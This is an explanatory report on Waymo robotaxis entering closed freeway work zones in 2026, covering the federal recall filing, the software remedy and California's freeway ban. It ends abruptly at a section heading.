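# Waymo robotaxi incursions into freeway work zones and the California freeway ban of November 2026

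## Waymo's freeway service and how a work zone is closed to traffic

In April, May and November 2026, Waymo driverless taxis drove into freeway work zones that crews had closed to traffic in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman as saying that the cars pose "an imminent hazard to public safety" there. Road crews often have little more than a row of cones separating them from traffic, so they depend on every driver, human or not, to stay outside it.

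A work zone is a stretch of road that a crew has closed or narrowed for construction or maintenance and marked with signs, cones, barriers or lights. An incursion is one entry by one vehicle into a closed work zone, so seven cars that follow each other through the same gap make seven incursions.

### How a robotaxi drives

A robotaxi is a taxi without a driver, ordered by the passenger in an app. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo grew out of a project Google started in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By January 2026 it was giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission.

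An ADS of this kind repeats the same basic steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) detect what surrounds the car. The software matches this picture against a detailed map, prepared beforehand by the company, that shows the road's lanes, ramps and signs in their usual state. It classifies nearby objects as trucks, pedestrians, cones and so on, and predicts where the moving ones will be a few seconds later. Then it compares possible paths and picks one, weighing progress along the route against the risk of hitting something or breaking a traffic rule.

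Construction makes several of these steps harder. The stored map shows an open lane where a crew put out cones an hour ago, so either the company has to learn of the closure in advance and mark it, or the sensors have to detect it as the car approaches. Even when the software detects every cone correctly, it may still choose a path between them if it gives another hazard more weight.

Waymo's remote assistance staff advise a driverless car when its software requests help or when someone flags the car, but the ADS still does the driving. On a freeway, this help has to come fast. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, so if an employee takes ten seconds to study the camera images and answer, the car will have traveled about 950 feet unless it has slowed down.

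As a last resort, a Waymo car can stop. Waymo told the commission that its ADS can reach a "minimal risk condition" when it meets circumstances outside its operating limits, which in practice means finding a safe place to pull over. Freeways have few such places compared with city streets. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), Waymo said when it launched its freeway service that the cars would try to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road. That plan requires an open exit, and road works can close exits.

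### From city streets to the freeway

For years Waymo's robotaxis carried the public only on surface streets, which made trips slower. In a race that a YouTuber staged across greater Phoenix in 2023, a Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished the 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo car took nearly 55 (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*).

Waymo moved onto freeways in stages. It had already driven millions of freeway miles, in heavy trucks as well as cars, with a specialist on board. In January 2024, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced that employees would begin riding on Phoenix freeways with no specialist in the car. Waymo has followed this order since. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it described driverless freeway testing there as the final step before offering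 freeway routes to public riders (*From the road*, 2026).

Public freeway service began on November 12, 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. No other company in the United States was then selling freeway rides without a human operator in the car, Insurance Journal reported. Riders who had opted in to new features got access first, and the app chose a freeway route only where it would save substantial time, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The service ran around the clock, and the cars drove at up to the speed limit. The Bay Area service covered more than 260 square miles, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo then had 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but these totals include cars that were not on freeways.

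Waymo described its preparation at some length but in general terms. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests on board, "comprehensive testing" and work with safety officials. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* gives more detail. Waymo tested on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads to find examples of crashes, system failures and transitions between freeways and surface streets. Its engineers then created more simulated cases by varying the conditions and the behavior of the car and other road users. The company also developed protocols for freeway driving with the California Highway Patrol. Its cars used the same software and sensors on freeways as in the city.

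None of these accounts mentions road works. Waymo may well have tested for them, given how many freeway miles it has driven, but its public descriptions don't show how thoroughly or with which kinds of closure.

Miami was next to get freeway service, in mid-April 2026. WLRN published *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026) on April 16. According to WSVN's *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access* (2026), the new routes ran along Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways. The 2025 launch announcement had named Austin and Atlanta as the places to follow. Austin's starting date is less certain. Waymo already had 300 cars there in April 2026, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), but Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, from May, does not list the city among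 the freeway markets. By November 17, Austin was on the list that Waymo gave to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, along with the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix and Miami, but Atlanta was not.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market in May, after the last of thirteen incursions it later reported to the federal government, to update its software for construction zones and flooded roads. In the federal recall report on the incursions, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. But public riders in Phoenix did not get their freeway routes back until July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon". In the weeks between, the cars presumably drove the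 freeways without paying passengers, as they had before the first launch. Austin was not among the cities waiting for a restart, so its public freeway service most likely began after July 29.

Most of Waymo's operating areas still had no freeway driving when the California restriction became public on November 17. Aguilar Prieto counted freeway driving in five of thirteen areas, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted five of fifteen. Waymo also halted driverless freeway trips in its markets outside California. It told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it did so to "evaluate our performance".

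### How a crew closes a freeway

American road crews follow the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which the Federal Highway Administration publishes. California's transport department, Caltrans, maintains the state's own edition. The distances below follow the federal manual for a 12-foot lane on a freeway with a 65 mph limit. Actual closures vary with the site.

A driver approaching a lane closure, where the other lanes stay open, first sees orange warning signs. On a freeway there are typically three, the first about a mile before the road itself changes. They warn of road work, then show which lane is ending. Next comes the arrow board, a panel of bright lamps, usually on a trailer on the shoulder, that displays a flashing arrow pointing toward the open lanes.

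At the arrow board the cones begin. They run diagonally across the closing lane in a line called a taper, which pushes traffic sideways little by little. For speeds of 45 miles per hour and above, the manual sets the length of the taper in feet by multiplying the width of the lane in feet by the speed in miles per hour:

$$L = W \times S = 12 \times 65 = 780 \text{ feet}$$

The spacing between cones in the taper, in feet, should not exceed the speed limit in miles per hour, so here the maximum is 65 feet. Past the taper, the cones run straight along the edge of the closed lane, and the maximum spacing doubles to 130 feet.

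Crews often leave the first stretch of the closed lane behind the cones empty, so that a driver who has missed every earlier warning has some room to stop. The manual's stopping distance at 65 miles per hour is 645 feet. Crews often park a heavy truck with a crash cushion on its back at the far end of this stretch. Next is the work area, with people on foot, machinery and trucks, and after it the cones lead traffic back into the full width of the road.

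For bigger jobs a crew may close all lanes in one direction, usually at night. Tapers close one lane after another until all traffic has to leave at an exit. The crew also has to close the entrance ramps further along, which would otherwise feed cars into the closed road. It puts up signs that the ramp is closed and sets cones or barricades across its mouth. A driver coming from a city street sees only a sign or two and these cones or barricades, without the mile of warning signs and the arrow board used on the freeway. In the spring incursions, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

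Cones guide traffic but do not physically stop it, so a car can drive between them. They are light and soft so that a car can knock one over with little harm to anybody, and crews can put out hundreds in a night and pick them up before morning. The gaps also let the crew's trucks enter and leave. A Jaguar I-PACE, the car in most of Waymo's fleet, is about 7 feet wide and a little over 15 feet long, so a gap of 130 feet is more than eight times its length. A car changing lanes can pass between the cones without touching any, and more easily if traffic has slowed. Concrete barriers close the gap, but crews mostly use them for jobs that stay in place for weeks or longer. Human drivers know by convention that a row of cones is a boundary, but an ADS has to infer that boundary from a series of small separate objects with clear pavement between them.

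A car moving at freeway speed inside a work zone is dangerous even if its sensors work perfectly. Workers there assume that no traffic will come through, so they step out from behind trucks and back machines across the lane. There is no queue of slower cars to hold the car back, and at 65 miles per hour it covers an empty 645-foot stretch in less than seven seconds. The energy a crash must absorb rises with the square of the speed, so the same car carries nearly seven times as much at 65 as at 25. This is why the defect Waymo reported includes driving "at speed", since a car that strays behind the cones and crawls toward the next way out is a much smaller threat than one that continues as if the road were open.

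### Who regulates what

Three agencies have a say over a Waymo car on a California freeway, and each has a different part of it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency for vehicle safety. It deals with defects, and does not license drivers or approve cars before they go on sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report and remedy it. This process is called a recall even when no car goes back to a workshop. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall in a letter listing 3,871 affected systems. Waymo owns all the cars, so there were no other owners or dealers to notify, and the remedy was a software update and changes in how the company runs its fleet.

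The California DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the state's roads, and on what terms. A company starts by testing with a safety driver in the car, moves on to driverless testing, and only then applies for a deployment permit, which lets it serve the public. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes the rules the department adopted on April 28, 2026. A maker of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and submit a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the police issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without revoking its whole permit. The November 11 freeway restriction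 is such a limit, since Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on surface streets.

Waymo has held its deployment permit since September 2021. The permit is based on an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions that the cars can handle. The domain Waymo described to the utilities commission covers all types of road, including freeways, at every speed limit and every hour of the day. It excludes widespread snow or ice but not construction, although Waymo notes that it may restrict its cars "around certain road features" when it sees fit. Waymo was therefore largely responsible for keeping its cars away from closed freeways.

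The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether Waymo may carry passengers and charge them, and oversees how it looks after them during rides. After the state DMV expanded Waymo's territory on November 21, 2025, the company still needed the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan before it could sell rides there. The commission had approved freeway driving as part of Waymo's passenger service in March 2024, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, about twenty months before the first member of the public took a freeway ride.

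Neither California agency has authority in Arizona, so of the three agencies, only NHTSA could require a remedy covering work zones in both Phoenix and the Bay Area.

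## The federal recall report on thirteen incursions in April and May 2026

In June 2026, Waymo reported thirteen incursions to NHTSA, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo described them in two paragraphs of a four-page form, and most of what the public knows about the spring incidents comes from those paragraphs.

Federal rules required the company to file the report. *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The first report must at least identify the company and the equipment and describe the defect. The manufacturer can submit other items when it has them, including a chronology of the main events behind its decision.

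There are two public versions of the report. The first, which NHTSA received on June 17, gives only an outline of the planned remedy. Waymo rewrote that part for the July 2 version, after it had updated the cars. It kept the chronology word for word, so the later version adds nothing about what happened on the road.

### Phoenix, April 11 and April 19

The earliest incursion in the report took place on Saturday, April 11, when a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs, drove past them and entered a freeway work zone. The same thing happened five more times on Sunday, April 19.

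Waymo counted "events" in Phoenix and cars in the Bay Area. The usual total of thirteen incursions assumes that each of the six Phoenix events involved a single car, which is the natural reading.

Waymo mentions signs at the ramps but no cones or barricades, which crews normally set across the entrance to a closed ramp. Whether they were there matters because missing a sign and driving up an unobstructed ramp is a simpler mistake than steering around a barricade. Waymo also does not specify what kind of ramps these were. A car entering from a city street would have been moving fairly slowly, but one on a ramp between two freeways could have passed the signs at close to full speed.

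The roads, the times and the work sites are not public for either date. For April 19 it is at least possible to list some places where a car could have met a closed ramp, because Arizona's transport department announces its closures ahead of each weekend. ADOT (2026) scheduled two full closures from Friday evening until 5 a.m. on Monday, April 20:

- State Route 51 northbound, from Interstate 10 to Colter Street in Phoenix
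- Loop 202 (the Santan Freeway) eastbound, from Price Road to Arizona Avenue in Chandler

The map in ADOT's *Weekend Freeway Travel Advisory* (2026) also shows some smaller projects. From 9 p.m. that Sunday, crews were to narrow Loop 101 westbound between Interstate 17 and 51st Avenue and close its on-ramp at 27th Avenue. At 11:30 p.m., they were to close the northbound on-ramp to Interstate 17 at Deer Valley Road until mid-June.

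No public information connects a Waymo car to any of these sites, but their closure times show that the date alone doesn't establish whether an incursion happened by day or at night. Both full closures lasted all of April 19, so a car could have entered either one in daylight. An incursion on that date could only have happened after 9 p.m. at 27th Avenue and after 11:30 p.m. at Deer Valley Road.

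It is also unclear whether the five cars used one ramp or several. Waymo's cars share software and a map, so if the software misread one ramp, several cars could have made the same mistake there before anyone noticed. Errors at five different ramps would suggest a more general weakness. Waymo reviewed each event, so it must know which it was.

In the Phoenix account, Waymo called the work zones "pre-planned". If they were the kind of closure that ADOT announces in advance, Waymo could have learned about them before the cars set out, rather than relying on sensors alone to detect them. It is unclear from the report whether Waymo had this information in April or whether the cars' maps included it.

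### The Bay Area, May 18

On Monday, May 18, seven Waymo cars on Bay Area freeways drove between the cones marking the neighboring lane as closed and entered lanes where construction was under way.

The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway in an open lane and moved into a closed one, whereas the Phoenix cars went onto a road, or at least a ramp, that they should not have entered. Waymo attributed the Bay Area lane changes to the ADS giving too much weight to other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the work zone, or both.

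Waymo also described the work zones differently. It wrote of "active construction" in the Bay Area but not in Phoenix, which suggests that Bay Area crews were at work when the cars came through. The report does not state how close any car came to a worker. The Bay Area account also omits the word "pre-planned", and the report does not establish whether the transport department announced the May closure in advance or the crew closed the lane at short notice. Waymo had responded to the Phoenix incursions with measures meant to improve its "awareness and response to freeway closures". If those measures applied in California, they should have helped with a closure announced in advance, but they may have been no use for one made at short notice.

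The report again gives no road, hour or work site, and the "San Francisco Bay Area" covers nine counties. Some press accounts give a more exact location than the report does. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, which carries a Bloomberg story, places the seven cars in San Francisco.

The only public clue to which freeway the seven cars were on comes from *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), in which a passenger, Elliot Slade, describes a ride in May that entered a work zone on Highway 101. His car may have been one of the seven, but this is unconfirmed because Waymo's report doesn't identify individual rides. Even if it was, the other six may have followed it through the same work zone or been on another freeway.

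### From the first review to the recall

Two groups at Waymo handled the incidents. The Field Safety Committee reviews events on the road and can restrict where the cars drive. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

The committee began a series of meetings about Phoenix on April 20, nine days after the first incursion on April 11 and one day after the next five. Waymo did not disclose when it learned of the first one. It may have found out within minutes, or only when the later five prompted a search through older records. Between April 11 and April 19, the company opened freeway routes to riders in Miami.

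The committee then restricted freeway driving until "operational mitigations" were in place. Waymo did not say when the restriction began or ended, or where it applied. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) took it to cover only Phoenix. A Phoenix-only restriction would explain why Waymo cars were on Bay Area freeways on May 18, but so would a wider one that Waymo had already lifted.

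The company moved faster after May 18. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until "the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". This was stricter than the April condition, which had required only mitigations.

The public heard about it on Thursday, May 21, when Waymo confirmed the pause. Waymo said it was adding "recent technical learnings" to its software, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It gave no details of the individual incidents at that point, according to Transport Topics. The dates and the number of cars came out with the recall in mid-June, about a month after the Bay Area incursions and more than two months after the first one in Phoenix.

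On June 1 the Safety Board reviewed the issue and asked for more information on how the cars performed around construction zones. It met again on June 8 and decided on a recall. Waymo did not publish the additional information or say what it showed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board examined the same thirteen incursions in more detail or a larger set of encounters with construction zones.

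NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the manufacturer's report June 12, four working days after the board's decision and within the limit of five. The earliest publicly available version is dated June 17.

The five-day deadline runs from when the company determines that it has a safety defect, so meeting it doesn't show that the company acted soon after the first incident. Here, the determination came 58 days after the first incident. The interval was much shorter in the flood case described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One empty car drove into high water on April 20, the company restricted its operations that day, and the Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The Field Safety Committee also began its Phoenix review on April 20, with six incursions to consider, but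 no recall followed until seven more cars had entered work zones in California.

Waymo may have had good reason to wait before deciding on a recall. It restricted freeway driving in April, and a company can reasonably want to know first whether the cause is a few badly signed ramps or a fault in its software. The wait was even longer for the cars that passed stopped school buses in 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the board decided on a recall 71 days after the first known event, by which time the company had already updated every car. Still, the April measures did not prevent the incursions in May, and the report on the incursions does not explain why Waymo had thought those measures sufficient.

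### What the recall covers

The recall covers 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, the system in its Jaguar cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

That percentage means something different here than in an ordinary car recall. After receiving a bad batch of bolts, a manufacturer may recall 10,000 cars and expect to find the fault in a few hundred. A software fault is in every car that runs the faulty version, even if the car never meets the conditions that trigger it. The 100% figure means that any of the 3,871 cars could have driven into a work zone in the wrong circumstances, but it doesn't measure how often those circumstances arise.

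Waymo recalled all the cars that were capable of driverless freeway operation, and only those. A car in a city without freeway service could therefore be included even if it had never carried a passenger on a freeway.

The flood recall, which Waymo reported in May, covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems, meaning every car that could operate without a driver as of April 20. The freeway recall included only the fifth generation but covered 3,871 cars as of May 19. Unless the fleet grew very quickly in those four weeks, nearly all of Waymo's driverless cars were probably capable of freeway driving, although the company offered freeway rides in only a few cities at the time.

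According to Waymo, products outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a driver, so they could not have made this mistake. The sixth-generation system's absence from the recall therefore does not show that it recognized work zones better than the recalled system.

The production dates are harder to interpret. They run from March 17, 2022, to May 19, 2026, the day of the second restriction. The end date makes sense because no car was supposed to be on a freeway without a driver after that day. The start date, however, is more than three years before Waymo sold its first freeway ride. The flood recall has the same start date, and so does an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The date looks like a standard starting point for the fifth-generation fleet rather than the day a particular fault appeared.

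In the school bus recall, by contrast, Waymo began the range on August 20, 2025, when it released the software that introduced the behavior. It named no such release for the work zones. The weakness may have been there from the start and become apparent only as the cars drove more freeway miles. Or a recent update may have made things worse, as with the school buses, and Waymo may have chosen the wider range because it was simpler or because it did not yet know the cause.

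### How much weight the report can bear

There is little reason to doubt that at least the thirteen reported incursions took place. Waymo had good reason to be accurate in what it did include, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime and the cars record where they go. The dates, the metropolitan areas and the number of cars are also unflattering to the company, which makes them easier to believe.

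The report is much less useful as a description of what happened in each case. Waymo wrote that its cars may drive "at speed" in work zones, but it gave no speed for any of the thirteen incursions. It also did not mention how far the cars traveled inside the work zones, how they got out, whether they had passengers, or whether remote assistance staff noticed. Transport Topics reported that there were no collisions or injuries, but Waymo wrote in the recall report only that such driving "increases the potential for collisions".

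NHTSA's letter does not fill these gaps and contains no findings from an inquiry of the agency's own. The agency restated the defect in its own words, without the causes Waymo had suggested, and asked the company to make sure that the summary "conforms to your records". NHTSA also required eight quarterly status reports followed by three annual ones, but such reports track how many units have received the remedy. Waymo said it had finished updating its driverless cars by June 29, so the later reports may add little.

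Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in both versions of the report. The omission is less serious than it looks, because the company also left that field blank in at least three earlier recall reports. This report differs from those in how much Waymo explained elsewhere on the form.

| Recall | Systems | Field for the cause | Details of the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | "NR" (not reported) | 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, no injuries |
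| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Blank | Date of the first event and the car's speed (5 mph), 12 citations, no collisions |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Blank | One empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Blank | 13 incursions by date and metropolitan area, no speeds, nothing on whether crashes occurred |

Waymo explained the fault more fully in the school bus report. Under the description of the defect, it wrote that the ADS stopped for the bus, judged that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to stop obstructing it. A change in how the software predicted the behavior of other road users had caused this. With that explanation, a reader can consider whether the repair addresses the cause. For the work zones, Waymo gave only one clause, whose "and/or" does not separate the cars that failed to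 recognize the cones from those that recognized them and drove through anyway.

Timing may partly explain this. Waymo had already repaired the school bus fault when it filed that report, but in mid-June it was still working on the freeway fault. By July 2, that explanation mostly no longer applied. Waymo had committed to restricting freeway driving until it identified the root causes, and it began resuming freeway driving on June 25. Either it knew the causes by then and kept them out of the revised report, or it resumed freeway driving without fully meeting its own condition. The first seems more likely because the revised report describes a specific software repair.

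Missing locations, however, are not unusual. Waymo did not name the city in its flood report either. Reuters placed that incident in San Antonio, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

Waymo described thirteen incursions to NHTSA, but the true number for the spring may be higher. Waymo wrote that the committee imposed the May restriction after "considering these and other events". It did not identify the other events, which may be the report's most consequential omission. They could be the six in Phoenix, which the report had already described. They could also be near misses, trouble with flooded roads, which Waymo was trying to fix during the same pause, or further incursions that Waymo did not list. The rule requires only the principal events behind a decision, so a company could leave some out and still comply.

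## The causes Waymo gave and the software repair of June 2026

Waymo gave two reasons why its cars might drive into a freeway work zone. One is "failing to recognize the construction zone". The other is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", meaning that the ADS entered the work zone to avoid something else on the road. Both appear in the defect description that Waymo sent to NHTSA in June and left unchanged in July.

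The recognition fault lies in the step where the ADS identifies what surrounds the car, and the priorities fault lies in the later step where it compares possible paths.

### Matching the causes to the incursions

The Phoenix incursions are easier to match to a cause. Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognize the ramp closure signs, which is a recognition failure, and it mentioned no other hazard there. It is also hard to think of a hazard that would push a car onto a closed ramp, since a car that skips a ramp usually continues along its road and loses a few minutes.

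Even without the signs, the ADS could have identified a closed ramp from cones, if the crew had set any out, or from its map, if the closure had been marked there. Missing the signs therefore explains only part of what went wrong on April 11 and 19. Either the cars had no other information about the closures, or that information did not affect their driving.

Because Waymo used "and/or", it is unclear which fault or faults affected each of the seven Bay Area cars on May 18. All seven may have had the same fault, some may have had one and some the other, or both may have combined in a single car.

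Waymo did not name the hazards either. On a freeway they could include a car braking hard ahead, a truck drifting over the line or debris in the lane. Waymo has not disclosed whether all seven cars drove through the same gap at different times. If they did, the hazard was probably a lasting one, such as a queue of slow traffic.

Waymo can probably tell the cases apart. Developers of automated cars record what the sensors detect and how the software interprets it, so Waymo's engineers should be able to check whether the software had registered the cones when it chose its path. The July version of the report came 45 days after the incursions and still used "and/or". Perhaps the seven cars did differ, or perhaps Waymo preferred one broad description that would cover all of them.

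### How both faults lead to the same act

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the faults. It is not Waymo's code, which the company has not published.

Suppose a car has a hazard in its own lane, and the lane next to it may be closed. Let $p$ be the probability, as the software estimates it, that the next lane is closed. Let $C$ be the cost the software assigns to entering a closed lane, and $H$ the cost it assigns to the hazard if the car stays where it is. The car moves over if

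$$p \times C < H$$

The left side is the expected cost of changing lanes. In the table, the hazard stays at $H = 20$ and the next lane really is closed.

| Software | $p$ | $C$ | $p \times C$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stays out |
| Fails to recognize the closure | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Enters |
| Has the wrong priorities | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 | Enters |
| Has a milder form of both faults | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Enters |

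In the second row, the software would give a closure enough weight if it detected one, but it classifies the lane as open. In the third row, it assigns a high probability to the lane being closed but gives the closure too little weight. Someone watching from the roadside would see a car driving between two cones in both cases, so the two failures can be distinguished only from the car's internal records.

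The last row shows why the "and" in Waymo's "and/or" matters. Neither of the milder faults would let the car in on its own, but together they do. The product is 50 with $p = 0.5$ and the proper $C$ of 100, and 27 with $C = 30$ and the proper $p$ of 0.9, and the car stays out in both cases. Engineers who tested recognition and priorities separately could find both good enough and miss the failure that the two faults cause together.

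The software can also get its priorities wrong by overestimating the hazard on the other side of the inequality. With $p = 0.9$ and $C = 100$, the car still enters if the software rates the hazard above 90, for example because it mistakes a slow truck for an imminent crash. Waymo's phrase about prioritizing other hazards fits this error as well as it fits a low $C$. Entering is sometimes the right choice, since a careful human driver would also swerve through the cones to escape a truck about to hit the car. By writing "inappropriately", Waymo was therefore conceding that the hazards did not justify what the cars did.

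The same inequality supports the view that Phoenix was a recognition failure. If skipping a ramp only means a detour, $H$ is small. At $H = 2$ and $C = 100$, the car takes the ramp only if its estimated chance of a closure is below 2%.

A real ADS is far more complicated. It compares many paths many times a second and updates its estimates as the car gets closer. Waymo's software may not calculate a separate probability of closure. But any system that weighs a closed lane against other dangers can go wrong in these two ways.

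### What the June update changed

The June version of the recall report only outlined the remedy: better avoidance of work zones, better detection that a car is already inside one, and "additional operational protocols". The July version submitted to NHTSA lists six changes, three that should help keep a car out of a work zone and three that apply once it is in one.

Waymo improved its software's recognition of freeway work zones, which in the toy example raises $p$ when a lane is closed. The company did not say which objects the software now recognizes better. The Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp and the Bay Area cars drove between cones, so better recognition of signs may not help with cones, or vice versa.

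Waymo also changed the ADS's priorities to give work zones more weight against other freeway hazards, which raises $C$ relative to $H$. This can make up for some weakness in recognition. For example, with $C = 300$, a car that estimates only a 0.1 chance of closure gets a product of 30 and stays out. However, the car would also stay out of any lane with an estimated chance of closure above about 7%, including many open lanes that it might need to get away from a real danger. If the software misses a closure completely, $p$ is zero and no value of $C$ will keep the car out, so Waymo needed the better recognition as well.

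The third preventive change is operational. Waymo wrote that it could now better identify "pre-planned" work zones and reduce the risk of cars entering them. It gave no details, but the obvious methods are to mark the closure on the cars' map, which sets $p$ close to 1 before any sensor detects a cone, or to route cars away from that freeway.

This part fits Phoenix best, where the work zones were planned in advance, but it depends on the schedule being right. Crews start late, finish early or move to the next exit, and some closures are unscheduled because they follow a crash or a burst pipe. Waymo had already taken measures after April to improve its awareness of freeway closures, and it did not separate those from what it added in June.

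The fourth change makes a car slow down when the ADS detects that it may be in a work zone. This reduces the harm an incursion can do but does not prevent one. Waymo did not publish the lower speed. If it were 25 miles per hour, for example, the stopping distance in the federal manual would fall from 645 feet to 155.

Slowing down also depends on recognizing the work zone, so it helps more when the fault is in the car's priorities than when it is in recognition. Software with the wrong priorities has already classified the lane as probably closed, so the car can brake as soon as it crosses the line of cones. If the software has classified the lane as open, the car will not brake until something changes that estimate. This may happen inside the work zone, where there is more to detect than at its edge, such as parked machinery, people on foot and an empty road ahead. Waymo's wording, that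 the car "may be" in a work zone, suggests that the software does not require certainty before slowing the car. With a low threshold, a car may brake wrongly on an open freeway, where it can be hit from behind.

The fifth change is a better response to emergency vehicles, again when the ADS detects that the car may be in a work zone. Neither of the stated causes involves emergency vehicles, so something else must have prompted this change. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a ride in May in which police chased a Waymo car through a work zone, and an incident like that would be reason enough for the change.

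In November, Potter reported, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break, in which they weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. As Waymo described it, the June change would have applied only if the software had detected a possible work zone at the time.

Finally, Waymo made "more Remote Assistance capability" available for cars that enter a freeway work zone. The report does not specify whether this means more staff, quicker alerts or new ways for staff to guide a car out. Remote assistance works best with the lower speed, because a car covers about 370 feet in ten seconds at 25 miles per hour, compared with about 950 feet at 65.

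Half of the remedy deals with cars that have already entered a work zone. This is sensible engineering, and it suggests that Waymo did not expect the other half to prevent every incursion.

### The return to the freeway

Waymo began updating the cars on June 16, eight days after its Safety Board decided on the recall. The company began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

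Waymo therefore began returning cars to the freeway up to four days before the last cars got the update. This was not necessarily a risk, because Waymo could have sent only updated cars there, but the report does not establish whether it did.

A bigger gap is that the recall report includes no test results. Waymo reported when the cars received the software and what it was meant to improve, but not how many work zones the updated cars had passed correctly, in simulation or on the road, or what standard they had to meet before the company let them back. Readers therefore cannot judge from the report how well the repair worked.

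### What a later incursion can mean

If a car enters a work zone after such an update, the simplest explanation is that the repair made the original fault rarer but did not eliminate it. The new software may recognize most closures but still miss an unusual one, perhaps where the cones are far apart or a truck hides the arrow board.

A new fault can also cause an incursion. An error in the map could place the closure in the wrong lane, or a dirty sensor could hide the cones. Either could send a car into a work zone even without the software weakness that Waymo repaired in June.

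Another possibility is a regression, where a later software release breaks something that used to work. Waymo releases new software regularly, and each release can shift the balance between $p$, $C$ and $H$, even unintentionally.

The last possibility is that the car was not among those recalled. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation ADS. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* concluded that the new Ojai vans "should not be affected" because they use the sixth generation. But Waymo had left other systems out of the recall because they could not drive on freeways without a driver. So once it allowed the vans to do so, nobody outside the company knew how well they recognized a work zone.

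Waymo could distinguish some of these explanations by running the sensor recordings from a later incursion through the June software. If the June software also steers into the closed lane, the repair missed the case. If it stays out, a later release probably made the software worse. Waymo has not published such a test.

Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 shows that an update can reach every car and address a fault the company understood well without ending the behavior that led to the recall. That fault was also one of priorities, since the ADS put getting out of the way of the bus above staying stopped for it. According to Waymo, the features behind the fault had been in the software before but caused this behavior only after the release of August 20, 2025. Waymo updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, but Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query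 for school bus* that the violations continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly a year had passed since the update, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. The later violations may also have had causes other than the one Waymo repaired.

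### The cause Waymo gave in November

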